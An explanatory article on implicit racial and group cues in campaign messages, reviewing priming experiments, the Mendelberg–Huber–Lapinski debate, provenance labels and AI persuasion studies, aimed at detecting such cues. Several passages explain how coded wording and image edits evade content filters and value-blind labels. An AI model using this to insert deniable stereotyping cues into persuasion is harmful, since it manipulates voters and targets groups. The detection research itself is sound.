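# Detecting implicit-cue manipulation in AI-generated persuasion

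## What implicit cues are and what it means to miss one

An implicit cue is a word, an image or a combination of the two that calls a social group or a stereotype to mind without naming it. For example, a television advertisement might show a Black man's mug shot while the narrator talks about violent crime. An explicit cue names the group or states the stereotype outright. Political scientists have studied both for decades, mostly in American election campaigns and mostly with race as the subject. The subject has become more practical because the generative AI tools that draft a campaign's text and retouch its pictures can also add implicit cues, on request or by accident. The usual safeguard, a label disclosing that AI was involved, doesn't show whether the message contains such a cue.

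### Naming a group and evoking it

The most widely used definition comes from the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. Mendelberg (2001), in *The Race Card*, calls a racial appeal explicit if it uses racial nouns or adjectives, such as "blacks" or "racial", to express hostility to Black Americans, to stereotype them or to present them as a threat. An implicit appeal has the same content without those words. On its face it is about something else, usually crime or welfare, and the racial reference looks incidental. An invented line for an invented candidate shows how little has to change:

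- Neutral: "Violent criminals are getting out early. Dana Reed will keep them in prison."
- Implicit: "Violent inner-city criminals are getting out early. Dana Reed will keep them in prison."
- Explicit: "Violent black criminals are getting out early. Dana Reed will keep them in prison."

"Inner city" literally describes a location, but Mendelberg notes in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008) that people have so often used it for run-down, mostly Black neighbourhoods that it now carries a racial association by itself. Putting a photograph of a Black man beside neutral wording would have the same effect. Mendelberg thinks pictures are easier to use, because few phrases have a clear racial association and still sound innocent.

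Paired versions are two versions of a message that differ only in the suspected cue, like the neutral and implicit lines above. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley used a pair in a telephone survey of 290 white Americans. They asked half the sample whether to spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes, and asked the other half the same question about "violent inner-city criminals". Racial attitudes predicted people's answers only when the question included "inner-city".

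The main virtue of Mendelberg's criterion is that it is easy to apply, but it classifies some cases oddly. In Chicago's 1983 mayoral race, the Republican Bernard Epton ran against Harold Washington, who became the city's first Black mayor, with the slogan "Epton . . . Before it's too late". Many observers thought the slogan was explicitly racial, but under Mendelberg's rule it was not, because none of its words refer to race. She concedes that the rule also classifies the crudest stereotypical pictures as "implicit". The term therefore describes the form of a message, and an implicit message need not be subtle. A message can also mention race without making an explicit racial appeal, as in "unemployment among black residents fell last year".

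A message that looks neutral can still bring race to mind. In one large experiment on television news, nearly half of the people who watched a crime story with no picture of a suspect later remembered seeing a Black suspect. Viewers can supply the missing image from habit. Mendelberg's strict standard for a nonracial message on crime or welfare therefore requires showing white people in the unflattering role.

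### Priming, and why subtlety might help

Priming means making an attitude that someone already holds weigh more in a later judgment, without necessarily changing the attitude. Suppose one voter scores high on racial resentment, a survey scale of attitudes toward Black Americans, and another scores low. Before seeing an advertisement they rate its sponsor 52 and 48 out of 100. Afterwards they rate him 60 and 40. Neither has revised any opinion of Black Americans, but that opinion now counts for more when they judge the candidate. The average rating is 50 both times, so a test that looked only at the average would find nothing. (A campaign would of course hope for a less even trade, and Mendelberg expects priming to win the sponsor support overall.)

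Mendelberg argues that a hidden cue primes people better than an open one because an open one violates a social norm. By the end of the civil rights era most white Americans had accepted racial equality as a standard of public conduct, and they keep to it partly to avoid censure and partly because they want to think well of themselves. Many of them also hold resentments and stereotypes. When they recognise an appeal as racist, they reject the message and grow wary of their own reaction to it. They do not censor themselves in this way when the appeal is implicit, because it seems to be about crime. On this theory the appeal works because it is subtle, and saying aloud what the picture implies should make it ineffective.

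Mendelberg's leading case is the 1988 presidential election. George H. W. Bush's campaign repeatedly told the story of Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who escaped while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison and raped a white woman. The campaign blamed Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, who was the state's governor. Nobody in the campaign mentioned that Horton was Black, but menacing photographs constantly showed it. By Mendelberg's account, public discussion treated the story as a criminal justice issue for nineteen of the campaign's twenty-two weeks. Then on October 21 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called it a racial appeal, the press began discussing whether it was, and Bush's ratings began to fall.

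The timing fits the theory, but much else happens in the last weeks of a presidential race, and Bush won. Experiments are better evidence, but their results conflict. Mendelberg counted seventeen that found racial effects from racial cues, while the largest study of its time found none from either implicit or explicit messages. The norm may also have weakened. *The "Racist Card"*, a 2026 conference abstract, says that recent tests of the model have failed and that scholars have attributed this to the erosion of egalitarian norms, an explanation the abstract disputes.

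### Other groups and other parties

If "racial nouns or adjectives" in the definition is replaced with "words for the group", the same test covers religion, gender, class and nationality. A leaflet that asks whether a woman is "tough enough" to be governor evokes a stereotype about women without stating it. A photograph of an opponent on a yacht, beside a line about taxes, does something similar with class. Mendelberg's example for nationality is Pat Buchanan, a Republican presidential contender in the 1990s, who referred to Mexican immigrants as "José". The name implies a nationality without stating it, although by her account such remarks made him one of the least subtle candidates of the period.

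One message can be explicit about one group and implicit about another. *White by Another Name?*, a set of four preregistered experiments with 4,307 Christian Americans, tested how people respond to claims that Christians face bias, which mention religion but not race. White Christians who read about anti-Christian bias perceived more bias against white people, but Black Christians did not. In a further experiment, white Christians judged a politician who voiced concern about anti-Christian bias to be more willing to fight for white people. This is the pattern of a dog whistle, a coded expression that has an innocent meaning for most people and a second meaning for some. Whether a text contains an implicit cue therefore depends on which group and which audience are being considered.

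It is less clear how widely the theory of the norm applies. Mendelberg extends it to anti-immigrant politics in Europe, but she sets race apart from gender and sexual orientation because American racial politics combines a strong norm of equality with lasting political conflict. Speakers have less reason to use coded language where no such norm restrains them, and exposing the code should harm them less.

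Research has concentrated on Republican appeals to white voters, but implicit cues also appear in Democratic politics. During the 2025 Democratic primary for New York mayor, as Gothamist reported in *Zohran Mamdani accuses pro-Cuomo super PAC of racism for altering his image* (2025), a flier came to light in which someone had made the beard of Zohran Mamdani, a Muslim candidate, darker and thicker. The text beside it included "Rejects Israel" and "Rejects Jewish Rights". The flier came from Fix the City, an outside spending group that supported Andrew Cuomo, the state's former Democratic governor. A cue can also undercut the side that uses it. In one of the experiments that Mendelberg reviews, white readers saw an argument for funding food stamps. Their racial attitudes shaped their opinion of the policy when the argument referred to "inner city families", but not when it referred to "working"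 Americans or the "poor".

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People who worry that AI could produce undetectable manipulation may have any of three independent failures in mind. The audience may not notice the cue. A content screen (software or moderators checking for slurs, threats or attacks on groups) may not flag it. Or a provenance check may find no trace of it, because the file's provenance record (metadata or a watermark showing how someone made and edited the file) is missing or lists nothing relevant.

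Present-day checks would miss the racial cue in the Horton photographs, even though it was in plain view. A filter for racial language would find none, and a provenance record would correctly show an ordinary photograph. If Mendelberg is right, the public also missed the cue for months.

Cuomo's campaign produced nearly the reverse in October 2025, when it posted an AI-generated video attacking Mamdani. Truthout's *Cuomo Under Fire for Islamophobic Comments as Campaign Deletes Racist AI Ad* describes scenes that included a Black man in a keffiyeh shoplifting and Mamdani eating rice with his hands. The campaign quickly deleted the video and said that a junior staffer had posted it in error. According to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, the Cuomo video did carry an AI label, so its origin was properly disclosed. Viewers still noticed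 the stereotypes at once. To detect them, a content screen would have needed to analyse the images and connect details such as the keffiyeh and the shoplifting with a prejudice.

The altered beard is a different case again. A voter who saw only the flier could not have known that the real beard was lighter; the change became obvious when Mamdani posted the original next to it. Screening the text for religious insults would have turned up statements about Israel and about Jewish rights, but no reference to Islam. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* includes cropping and adjustments of colour or contrast among the edits that a provenance record can hold. A darkened beard could appear in such a record as a colour adjustment, the same entry that a photographer's routine correction would leave.

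A cue can go "unnoticed by the audience" in more than one sense. Mendelberg claims that viewers take in the racial content just enough to process it, without registering that it is racial. Someone who had seen the Horton coverage could probably have said that Horton was Black, but might have denied that the story was about race, and denied even more firmly that race had affected their own vote. An awareness check, a question or task that tests whether people noticed a cue or its influence on them, will give different results depending on which of these it tests.

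### What a label leaves out

A value-blind label shows whether or how much AI changed a piece, but not what the change conveys. Examples include "Made with AI" and the sentence New York's election law requires on materially deceptive political media, which states only that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated".

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, draw a related distinction between process-based labels, which explain how content was made, and harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. They showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. So a label that doesn't address a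 post's meaning can still affect viewers, who draw their own conclusions from it.

Neither type fits an implicit cue well, though. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief in claims, and an implicit cue need not involve a false claim. If a correct statement about crime rates appears next to a genuine mug shot, a fact-checker has nothing to correct. If a label warns that the picture could mislead, a reader could reply that every part of it is accurate.

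Technical standards deliberately avoid the question of meaning. The main specification for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under the guiding principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification should make no "value judgments" about provenance data and should establish only whether the statements in a record are well formed, belong to the file and are free of tampering. Its glossary does define an "editorial transformation" as one that alters the intent or meaning of content, but stating the new meaning would be a separate task. A piece in Tech Policy Press argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to audiences. Such a signal is a judgment, which a campaign can contest in a way that it cannot contest a log entry. The standard therefore has a good reason to avoid questions of meaning, even though this means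 it does not cover implicit cues.

Another problem with labels that report the amount of change is that a small edit can alter a message more than a large one does. Such labels compare two files, by the share of pixels that differ or the number of words, but the message depends on associations that viewers bring with them, which are in neither file. AI software that sharpens an old photograph may alter nearly every pixel without changing its meaning. Darkening a beard alters a small patch, and adding "inner-city" to a survey question adds one hyphenated word. Choosing a real mug shot over a real photograph of a courthouse involves no edit at all. A threshold that ignored small changes would therefore miss some of the most pointed ones, while a rule that flagged every change would make them hard to find among routine edits such as colour corrections.

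### Effect without intent

A cue that has been shown to move viewers may still be unplanned. Arguments over campaign advertising tend to fail to separate why someone made an appeal, what it contains and how voters respond to it. Mendelberg separates them and classifies appeals by content alone. A racial appeal, she writes, is "defined by its content, not by its cause or by its effect". She concludes that the Horton appeal was largely a racial strategy, but she bases that on evidence about the campaign, not on the voters' response. She says that Ronald Reagan's anecdote about a "welfare queen" likely had a racial effect but perhaps no racial intent.

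The claims of anti-Christian bias are a similar case. In a University of Washington (2024) interview about that research, one of the researchers gave the example of former vice president Mike Pence, who is openly devout and probably means what he says about bias against Christians. White voters in particular may still hear those claims as a commitment to white people.

Mamdani and Fix the City dispute the intent behind the darker beard. Mamdani said the change "wasn't an accident" and was meant to make him look threatening. Fix the City told Gothamist that a vendor proposed the design, that the group immediately rejected it, and that someone put it online without the group's consent. The picture is the same under either account, and an experiment showing that the darker beard made voters more hostile would not help show which is true.

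Generative AI widens this gap because there may be no person who chose the cue. A staffer who asks an image generator for "a shoplifter in a corner shop" and posts the first result has chosen to depict crime, but may not have chosen the man's ethnicity. Conversely, someone can ask for a menacing face and get one that leaves viewers unmoved. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the prompts and rejected drafts, messages between the campaign and its vendor, or the same cue recurring across the campaign's material.

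## How much effect to expect from an implicit cue

Estimates of an implicit cue's effect range from zero to swings that would decide most elections. Small samples and flawed experiments explain some of that range. The rest comes from researchers using "effect" to mean different measurements, so it helps to begin with the arithmetic.

### What the priming effect measures

Researchers usually estimate priming by fitting an equation like this one to the answers of people who did and didn't see the cue:

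Y = a + bT + cR + d(T × R)

*Y* is the judgment the cue might influence, such as a candidate's rating out of 100. *T* is 1 for people who saw the cue and 0 for everyone else. *R* is an attitude people already held, here racial resentment, scaled from 0 for the least resentful person to 1 for the most resentful. Without the cue, the least resentful person gives a rating of *a*, and the gap between the least and most resentful people is *c*. The cue changes the least resentful person's rating by *b* and widens the gap by *d*, which is the priming effect.

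The two imaginary voters, whose ratings moved from 52 to 60 and from 48 to 40, fit this equation if the first has R = 1 and the second has R = 0. Then a = 48, b = −8, c = 4 and d = 16. With these values, the rating of a third voter with R = 0.5 doesn't change.

| | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| With the cue | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Change | −8 | 0 | +8 |

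The cue changes a person's rating by b + dR, here −8 + 16R, so its average effect depends on the audience's average resentment score. Mendelberg gives that average as 0.50 in a sample she drew in New Jersey and 0.60 in a national survey from 1988. With the invented coefficients above, the cue would gain the sponsor nothing in the first group and 1.6 points in the second. A sponsor who chooses the audience can turn priming into support. If a campaign could send the message only to people scoring above 0.75, it would gain more than 4 points from each of them and lose nothing from the people it left out.

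The effect of the same invented cue can therefore be reported accurately in several ways. The cue moves the average rating by between 0 and 1.6 points, and it widens the gap by 16 points. One could also report that resentment has a 20-point effect (c + d) among people who saw the cue, because their ratings run from 40 to 60. This last figure is the largest, but 4 of the 20 points were there before the cue.

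Mendelberg's theory predicts that d should be large for an implicit message and close to zero for an explicit one. Many experiments support the first prediction without testing the second.

### The experiments that found large effects

Mendelberg ran three experiments with white participants: 77 students in Michigan in 1992, 251 randomly drawn residents of two Michigan cities in 1993, and 228 randomly drawn residents of New Jersey in 1995. In the two larger experiments, participants watched television campaign news that included pictures of welfare recipients. She reports that implicit messages primed racial attitudes much more strongly than any other kind of message. In New Jersey, racial resentment made almost no difference to people's choice of candidate unless the candidate made a racial appeal.

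In the 1993 experiment, random assignment to the control group failed, as she acknowledges. Its members differed demographically from everyone else, so she had to drop them. Comparing the remaining groups can show that the implicit message did better than the explicit one, but not how far either moved people from where they would have been with no racial message.

Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White ran the closest independent test during the 2000 presidential campaign, with 346 adults, 293 of them white. They made a fictitious 30-second advertisement in which George W. Bush promised to cut "wasteful government programs" and to reform an unfair health care system. The script stayed the same and the pictures changed:

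- one version had pictures with no racial content;
- one showed Black people during the negative statements;
- one added white people during the positive statements, which invited a comparison;
- two reversed the stereotype, with either deserving Black people or undeserving white people.

According to Mendelberg, racial resentment had no significant effect on vote choice in a control group that saw no advertisement, but it had a 62-point effect among people who saw the version that portrayed Black people as undeserving. This c + d figure compares the most resentful viewers with the least resentful ones. It doesn't measure how many points the advertisement won Bush. The effect of attitudes unrelated to race did not grow in the same way, which makes it less likely that the advertisement simply got people thinking harder about politics.

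Valentino, Hutchings and White also timed people's responses to words such as "black", reasoning that people respond faster to a word when related ideas are already in mind. The version with undeserving Black people brought ideas about race to mind the most. The comparison version came second, although it contained the same pictures of Black people plus others, and the neutral pictures came third. Perhaps the contrast between the races made the cue too conspicuous to work as well, as Mendelberg's theory would predict.

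The reversed versions are the most useful for anyone trying to detect cues. Pictures of deserving Black people neutralised the influence of racial attitudes, but pictures of undeserving white people did not. So Black faces alone didn't prime racial attitudes; the effect depended on the statement they accompanied. Software that counted faces by race would give the harmful and neutralising versions the same score.

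The 346 participants were split into six groups of fewer than sixty each, and the sample leaned heavily Democratic. A limited follow-up with 314 people in the Detroit area, this time interviewed face to face at home, found a similar pattern. Hurwitz and Peffley's national survey supports the same conclusion with an even smaller cue, the words "inner-city" in a question. When the question included those words, racial attitudes predicted answers about prisons better than party, ideology, fear of crime or belief in the fairness of the justice system did.

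Average shifts are smaller. In the largest of the older experiments, Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar showed 2,331 Los Angeles residents a real crime story with or without a suspect's mug shot. Among white viewers, the racial cue raised support for punitive remedies, and the tendency to blame crime on the criminal's character, by 4 to 6 percentage points. In an earlier experiment by Valentino, a five-second mug shot of two minority suspects cut Bill Clinton's lead over Bob Dole by 22 points. But that study split 289 participants into six groups, and with about fifty people per group, chance alone can easily move a lead by fifteen points. For one exposure to one cue, 4 to 6 points is the better guess.

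Voters may see the same pairing hundreds of times. Martin Gilens found that public opposition to generous welfare grew in the 1960s and 1970s while the news media exaggerated the link between poverty and Black Americans, then fell in the 1980s when coverage showed more white people in need. This is a correlation, and much else changed over those decades, including the economy. Still, it's a reason not to treat the effect of one mug shot as the maximum effect of such pictures.

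### The null result of 2006

In *The "Race Card" Revisited*, Huber and Lapinski (2006) reported two experiments with over 6,300 respondents, well over twice as many as in the largest of the seventeen experiments in Mendelberg's review. In the first, people saw an implicit advertisement against welfare, an explicit one or an unrelated one. Both welfare advertisements pictured a Black woman on welfare, and the explicit one added that too many recipients, "especially blacks", took advantage of taxpayers. The second experiment added two versions picturing a white woman, one of which used the explicit soundtrack.

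People tended to reject the explicit message, as Mendelberg had predicted. But the implicit message primed racial resentment no better than the explicit one, and by Mendelberg's reading neither had a statistically significant effect on the weight of racial attitudes. Huber and Lapinski attribute this to education. Mendelberg's theory requires people whose resentment responds to an implicit message but who would reject an explicit one. Huber and Lapinski argue that these are two different groups, because better-educated respondents resist priming, while both kinds of message slightly activate resentment among the less educated. Mendelberg objects that the result for the less educated was not statistically significant, and that other researchers found strong priming in highly educated samples.

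Mendelberg's other objections, published in 2008, concern the experiments themselves. She first argues that participants could barely tell the implicit and explicit messages apart. To check that people had noticed the difference, Huber and Lapinski asked whether it was good for democracy that groups run "these types of ads". Answers to the two versions differed by 7 percentage points in one experiment and 6 in the other. Mendelberg points out that with thousands of respondents, even a gap that small can be statistically significant.

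That criticism of the question is fair, but it supports less than she claims. She also argues, rightly, that the question is vague and mixes views about welfare with views about race. Similar answers to such a question can't show that the messages seemed similar. One advertisement said "especially blacks" aloud and the other did not. It is hard to believe that people who heard both would have missed the difference. Gilliam had also found measurable effects on opinions of welfare using the same pictures.

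Her second objection is about timing. Huber and Lapinski asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisement, and those questions may have primed everyone, including the control group. In the earlier example, suppose the questions alone widened the gap between the most and least resentful voters from 4 points to 16. An advertisement that would otherwise have widened it to 20 would then add only 4 points, and its effect would look weak. Huber and Lapinski knew of this risk and accepted it because, if they had asked afterwards, the advertisement might have changed the answers about race. That worry was reasonable, since Gilliam and Iyengar's crime stories did raise resentment.

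This is the strongest of the three objections, since earlier questions in a survey do affect how people answer later ones. But it is also a problem for Mendelberg's side, because if a few survey items can use up a cue's effect, an election season full of open argument about race might do the same, and the cue would add little for voters who follow the news.

Mendelberg also doubts that most participants saw Huber and Lapinski's advertisement, which was delivered over the internet to television sets in their homes. In another study by Lapinski that used the same system, technical problems kept 4,614 of 7,464 people (62 percent) from receiving the advertisement. Mendelberg assumes a similar failure rate for Huber and Lapinski's study but has no direct evidence of it. In a footnote, she gives more recent success rates of 75 to 78 percent for the same survey company, though these exclude academic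 studies.

Even if 62 percent of people missed the advertisement, as in her pessimistic estimate, that could hide a modest effect but could not by itself reconcile this study with the largest effects in the earlier literature. Suppose that the seven groups had about 900 people each, and that opinions varied about as much as racial attitudes did, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin of error on d would then be about 0.09. With 62 percent missing the advertisement, a true priming effect of 0.60 would have shrunk to about 0.23, which is still easy to detect. A true effect of 0.20 would have shrunk to about 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

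In *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, Huber and Lapinski (2008) called these concerns unfounded and said the studies supporting the model had serious weaknesses in design and execution. Mendelberg replied in *Racial Priming Issues in Research Design and Interpretation*. According to her summary, Huber and Lapinski maintained that they had found priming in a subgroup and that the literature she cited does not address the difference between implicit and explicit messages.

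They have a good point about the literature, because the studies of the "inner-city" question, the mug shots and the Bush advertisement all compare an implicit cue with a neutral or reversed one, and none includes an openly hostile message. The seventeen experiments are good evidence that implicit cues can prime racial attitudes, and Mendelberg's rejoinder lists this as a point of agreement between the two sides. There is much less evidence that explicit messages fail, and a good part of it comes from her own experiments. Mendelberg had already conceded in her first reply that her claim about explicit messages might be "too unqualified". She cited research in which white men in the South were receptive to explicit racial messages, and she suggested that an open message may work if it sounds like a policy disagreement rather than contempt for a group.

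### The same words with different audiences

Ismail White was one of the few other researchers to include an explicit condition, and he also recruited Black participants. In *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (2007), he had people read a news article in which two invented congressmen, one from each party, disagreed. In the first experiment, just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Democrat opposed the war for one of three reasons: the lack of United Nations support, more pressing needs at home such as poverty and health care, or the danger to poor, Black and Hispanic soldiers. In the second experiment, in 2006, the Democrat defended food stamps on behalf of "working", "poor", "inner-city" or African-American families. The control groups read about something unrelated.

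White estimated how strongly white participants' negative attitudes toward Black people predicted their opinions after each article. He measured those attitudes by coolness toward Black people in the Iraq experiment and by stereotyping in the other. All variables run from 0 to 1, and the last column below gives the equation's d.

| Article | Kind of cue | Weight of the attitude | Change from control |
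|---|---|---|---|
| *Support for the war* | | | |
| Unrelated | Control | −0.20 | |
| United Nations support | Nonracial | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Needs at home | Implicit | 0.80 | +1.00 |
| Minority soldiers | Explicit | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| *Support for food stamps* | | | |
| Unrelated | Control | 0.28 | |
| "Working" families | Nonracial | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| "Poor" families | Implicit | −0.13 | −0.41 |
| "Inner-city" families | Implicit | −0.54 | −0.82 |
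| African-American families | Explicit | 0.34 | +0.06 |

Only the needs-at-home and "inner-city" articles significantly changed the weight of the attitude. In both cases an argument from the left moved the most prejudiced white readers to the right, toward supporting the war and away from supporting food stamps. This pattern fits Mendelberg's theory, but the estimated sizes of the changes are unreliable. Only 24 white people read the needs-at-home article, and 24 were in its control group. White's standard errors imply that the true change could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6, a range that excludes zero but is far too wide to establish the size of the effect. The change for "poor" families is half as large as for "inner-city" families, and with groups this small, a real effect could easily miss significance.

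In the food stamp experiment, 2 percent of white people in the control group named crime as one of the country's three most important issues, compared with 24 percent after the implicit "inner-city" article and 20 percent after the explicit one about African-American families. Very few people gave this answer (roughly one in the control group and eight after the "inner-city" article). Still, the results suggest that the explicit article, like the implicit one, brought the stereotype to mind, but that its readers then kept their racial attitudes out of their opinion on food stamps.

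Black participants responded in almost the opposite way. White measured how closely they tied their own fortunes to those of Black people in general. A stronger sense of shared fate predicted lower support for the war and higher support for food stamps, and this link was clearest after the explicit articles. The phrase "inner-city" did not strengthen the link, but it raised the share of Black readers who named crime as a leading issue from 19 to 37 percent. Readers with both a strong group identity and concern about crime were the least supportive of food stamps. White's explanation is that the phrase brought to mind a part of the Black community from which they wanted to distance themselves.

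In White's explicit messages, a politician spoke up for Black soldiers and families. The white readers did not connect these messages with their own racial attitudes, but this doesn't show how they would have responded to a politician attacking Black people. An effect size (d) estimated from a white audience also can't be applied to the whole electorate, since the same phrase activated different attitudes in Black readers.

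### Explicit appeals after the Obama years

Later experiments mostly contradicted the second half of Mendelberg's theory, which says that explicit racial appeals fail. In four nationally representative survey experiments, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018, *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric*) found that racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on people's judgments whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many people recognised that a message was hostile to a racial group, but it no longer angered or disturbed them. This undercuts Mendelberg's explanation that explicit appeals fail because people reject a message once they recognise its hostility.

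The result has two possible explanations. Both kinds of message may now prime racial attitudes equally well, or those attitudes may already influence American politics so strongly that neither kind adds much, which would mean a large c and a d close to zero. The phrase "the end of racial priming" in the paper's title suggests the second explanation. If that is right, a single cue is less dangerous than the early experiments implied, because resentful voters would have applied their resentment anyway.

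The change varies by group. In *No, You're Playing the Race Card*, Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood (2019) ran one experiment before Donald Trump's rise and another after his 2016 victory. The prediction that implicit messages beat explicit ones held consistently for appeals against Latinos, but it failed sometimes for appeals against immigrants and every time for appeals against Black Americans. The researchers attribute the failures partly to tolerance of open hostility. They also found that white Americans are good at spotting the racial content of a message that pairs a group with an issue politicians habitually attach to it. An implicit message can therefore lose its advantage because people object less to explicit ones or because they recognize its racial content.

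*Trumping the Equality Norm* (Anspach, 2021) used realistic material, Trump's own tweets, and found that both implicit and explicit ones led people high in racial resentment to express more negative stereotypes. Expressing stereotypes is a different outcome from a vote or a policy opinion, but here too the effect was not limited to implicit cues.

The usual explanation is that the norm against open racism has weakened, but *The "Racist Card"* disputes this. Racial rhetoric did become more common. *Dog Whistles to Bullhorns* (Valentino, Newburg and Neuner, 2018) analysed presidential campaigns from 1984 onward and found more of it in 2016. Private opinion fits the explanation less well. Hopkins and Washington surveyed a panel of Americans in thirteen waves between 2008 and 2018 and found that, by most measures, white Americans expressed less prejudice against Black and Hispanic people after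 the 2016 campaign than before it (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2019, *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?*).

Those findings are compatible if the norm has two parts, one about what a person should believe and one about what a politician may say. People can keep accepting the first part while getting used to politicians who violate the second. But this is a guess, and the question remains open. In 2021, *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, by Valenzuela and Reny, still listed as a question for future work whether implicit messages prime white Americans at all.

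### Influence without awareness

The fear of undetectable manipulation rests on the idea that a cue works because nobody notices it. Laboratory experiments have shown that this can happen. In one common design, researchers flash the word "black" or "white" on a screen too briefly for people to report having seen it, then ask them to pick out real words from strings of letters. After "black", people recognise words for negative stereotypes faster and more accurately than words for positive ones. Mendelberg relies on hundreds of studies of this kind, though she acknowledges that the tasks are often remote from political decisions. A campaign photograph also stays in view for seconds or weeks, while the flashed words last only milliseconds.

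Brain imaging only partly supports the idea. *The Neural Mechanisms of Race Priming in American Politics* compared explicit and implicit racial primes in a scanner. Areas associated with detecting conflict and controlling one's responses were more active after explicit primes, which fits the claim that people check themselves when they notice race. The idea also predicts that implicit primes will produce more activity in areas linked to automatic responses, but the researchers didn't find a substantial increase.

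Psychologists also use "implicit" for a kind of attitude, meaning an automatic association that shows up in reaction times and may differ from the opinion a person states. An implicit attitude is different from an implicit cue, since an explicit message can also leave an automatic association in someone who consciously rejects the message. Timothy Ryan and Yanna Krupnikov have studied political messages that change implicit and stated attitudes separately. An audience that says it was unimpressed may therefore have formed new associations, although a faster reaction to a word doesn't show that anyone will vote differently.

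### What a sender gains from subtlety

A reasonable starting estimate is that a single exposure shifts average opinion by a few percentage points. The shift may be much larger among people who already hold the relevant attitude, but the cue may add almost nothing where that attitude already dominates people's judgments. These estimates come from human-written advertisements, articles and survey questions in American politics, mostly about race, so they are a first guess for AI-written messages about other groups.

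How well a sender hides a cue is a poor guide to how much harm it does. If explicit appeals against Black Americans now work as well as implicit ones, a reviewer has no grounds for assuming that a crude message will backfire or that a subtle one is especially powerful. Checking whether people notice a cue doesn't show how harmful it is either, because Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek's respondents noticed the hostility, and racial attitudes still shaped their judgments.

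Implicit cues may still persuade better than explicit ones in appeals against Latinos. In other appeals, their main remaining benefit may be deniability. Anspach recounts that when Trump questioned Barack Obama's birth certificate, critics called it thinly veiled racism, while his defenders replied that it was a legitimate issue with nothing to do with race. That defence is much harder to make for a message that names the group. The same ambiguity helps a message get past a content filter. If a campaign changes "violent black criminals" to "violent inner-city criminals", the sentence may lose none of its effect on resentful voters, and a filter for racial terms will no longer stop it.

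## Testing the AI system that writes the message

People wrote the advertisements, articles and survey questions behind those estimates. If an AI system drafts the message, it matters how persuasive the system is and whether it adds implicit cues that nobody requested. Researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness in some detail but have done far less to look for implicit cues, although some of their methods would also work for this.

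### Persuasion through facts

AI systems seem to persuade mainly by presenting a lot of facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The model tried to move participants towards a set position, and they rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100 relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Adapting the conversation to the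 individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Although the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

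In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues also found that AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with real campaign advertisements, which none of the experiments above did. They made the comparison in the first of two experiments, which together included 19,145 Americans. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. A conversation with one of four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for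 the chatbots and an estimated 5.9 for a video. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier experiment because a technical fault had left the video blank.

In their results, the instruction to use facts made no difference on average, but it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. GPT-4.1 moved opinion by 17.1 points without the instruction and 12.7 points with it.

Part of the chatbots' lead probably comes from the format. The typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. That difference is about as large as the chatbots' whole lead over the immigration video, but smaller than their lead over the minimum wage video. The chatbots' lead may therefore overstate what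 AI adds to leaflets and advertisements, which are one-way messages.

A model's instructions also greatly affect how persuasive it is. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than a model without those instructions. Models that only discussed the issue had no detectable effect.

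### Why these results don't cover implicit cues

An implicit cue could have influenced people in any of these conversations without showing up in the results. The researchers mainly report how far average agreement moved, not whether an attitude such as racial resentment began to have more influence on people's views. Their explanation of why AI persuades also relies on counting checkable claims, which would miss a cue like "inner-city" because it is not a claim. The chatbots produced only text, so there were no pictures to examine.

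Counting claims can hide a cue. Suppose a chatbot argues for longer prison sentences by describing three burglaries, all real and all in the same mostly Black neighbourhood. A fact-checker would record three accurate claims, and the analysis would attribute any effect to information. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average effect among 13 experimental conditions. This is strong evidence that quantity matters, but it doesn't show which facts the models selected or what those facts brought to mind.

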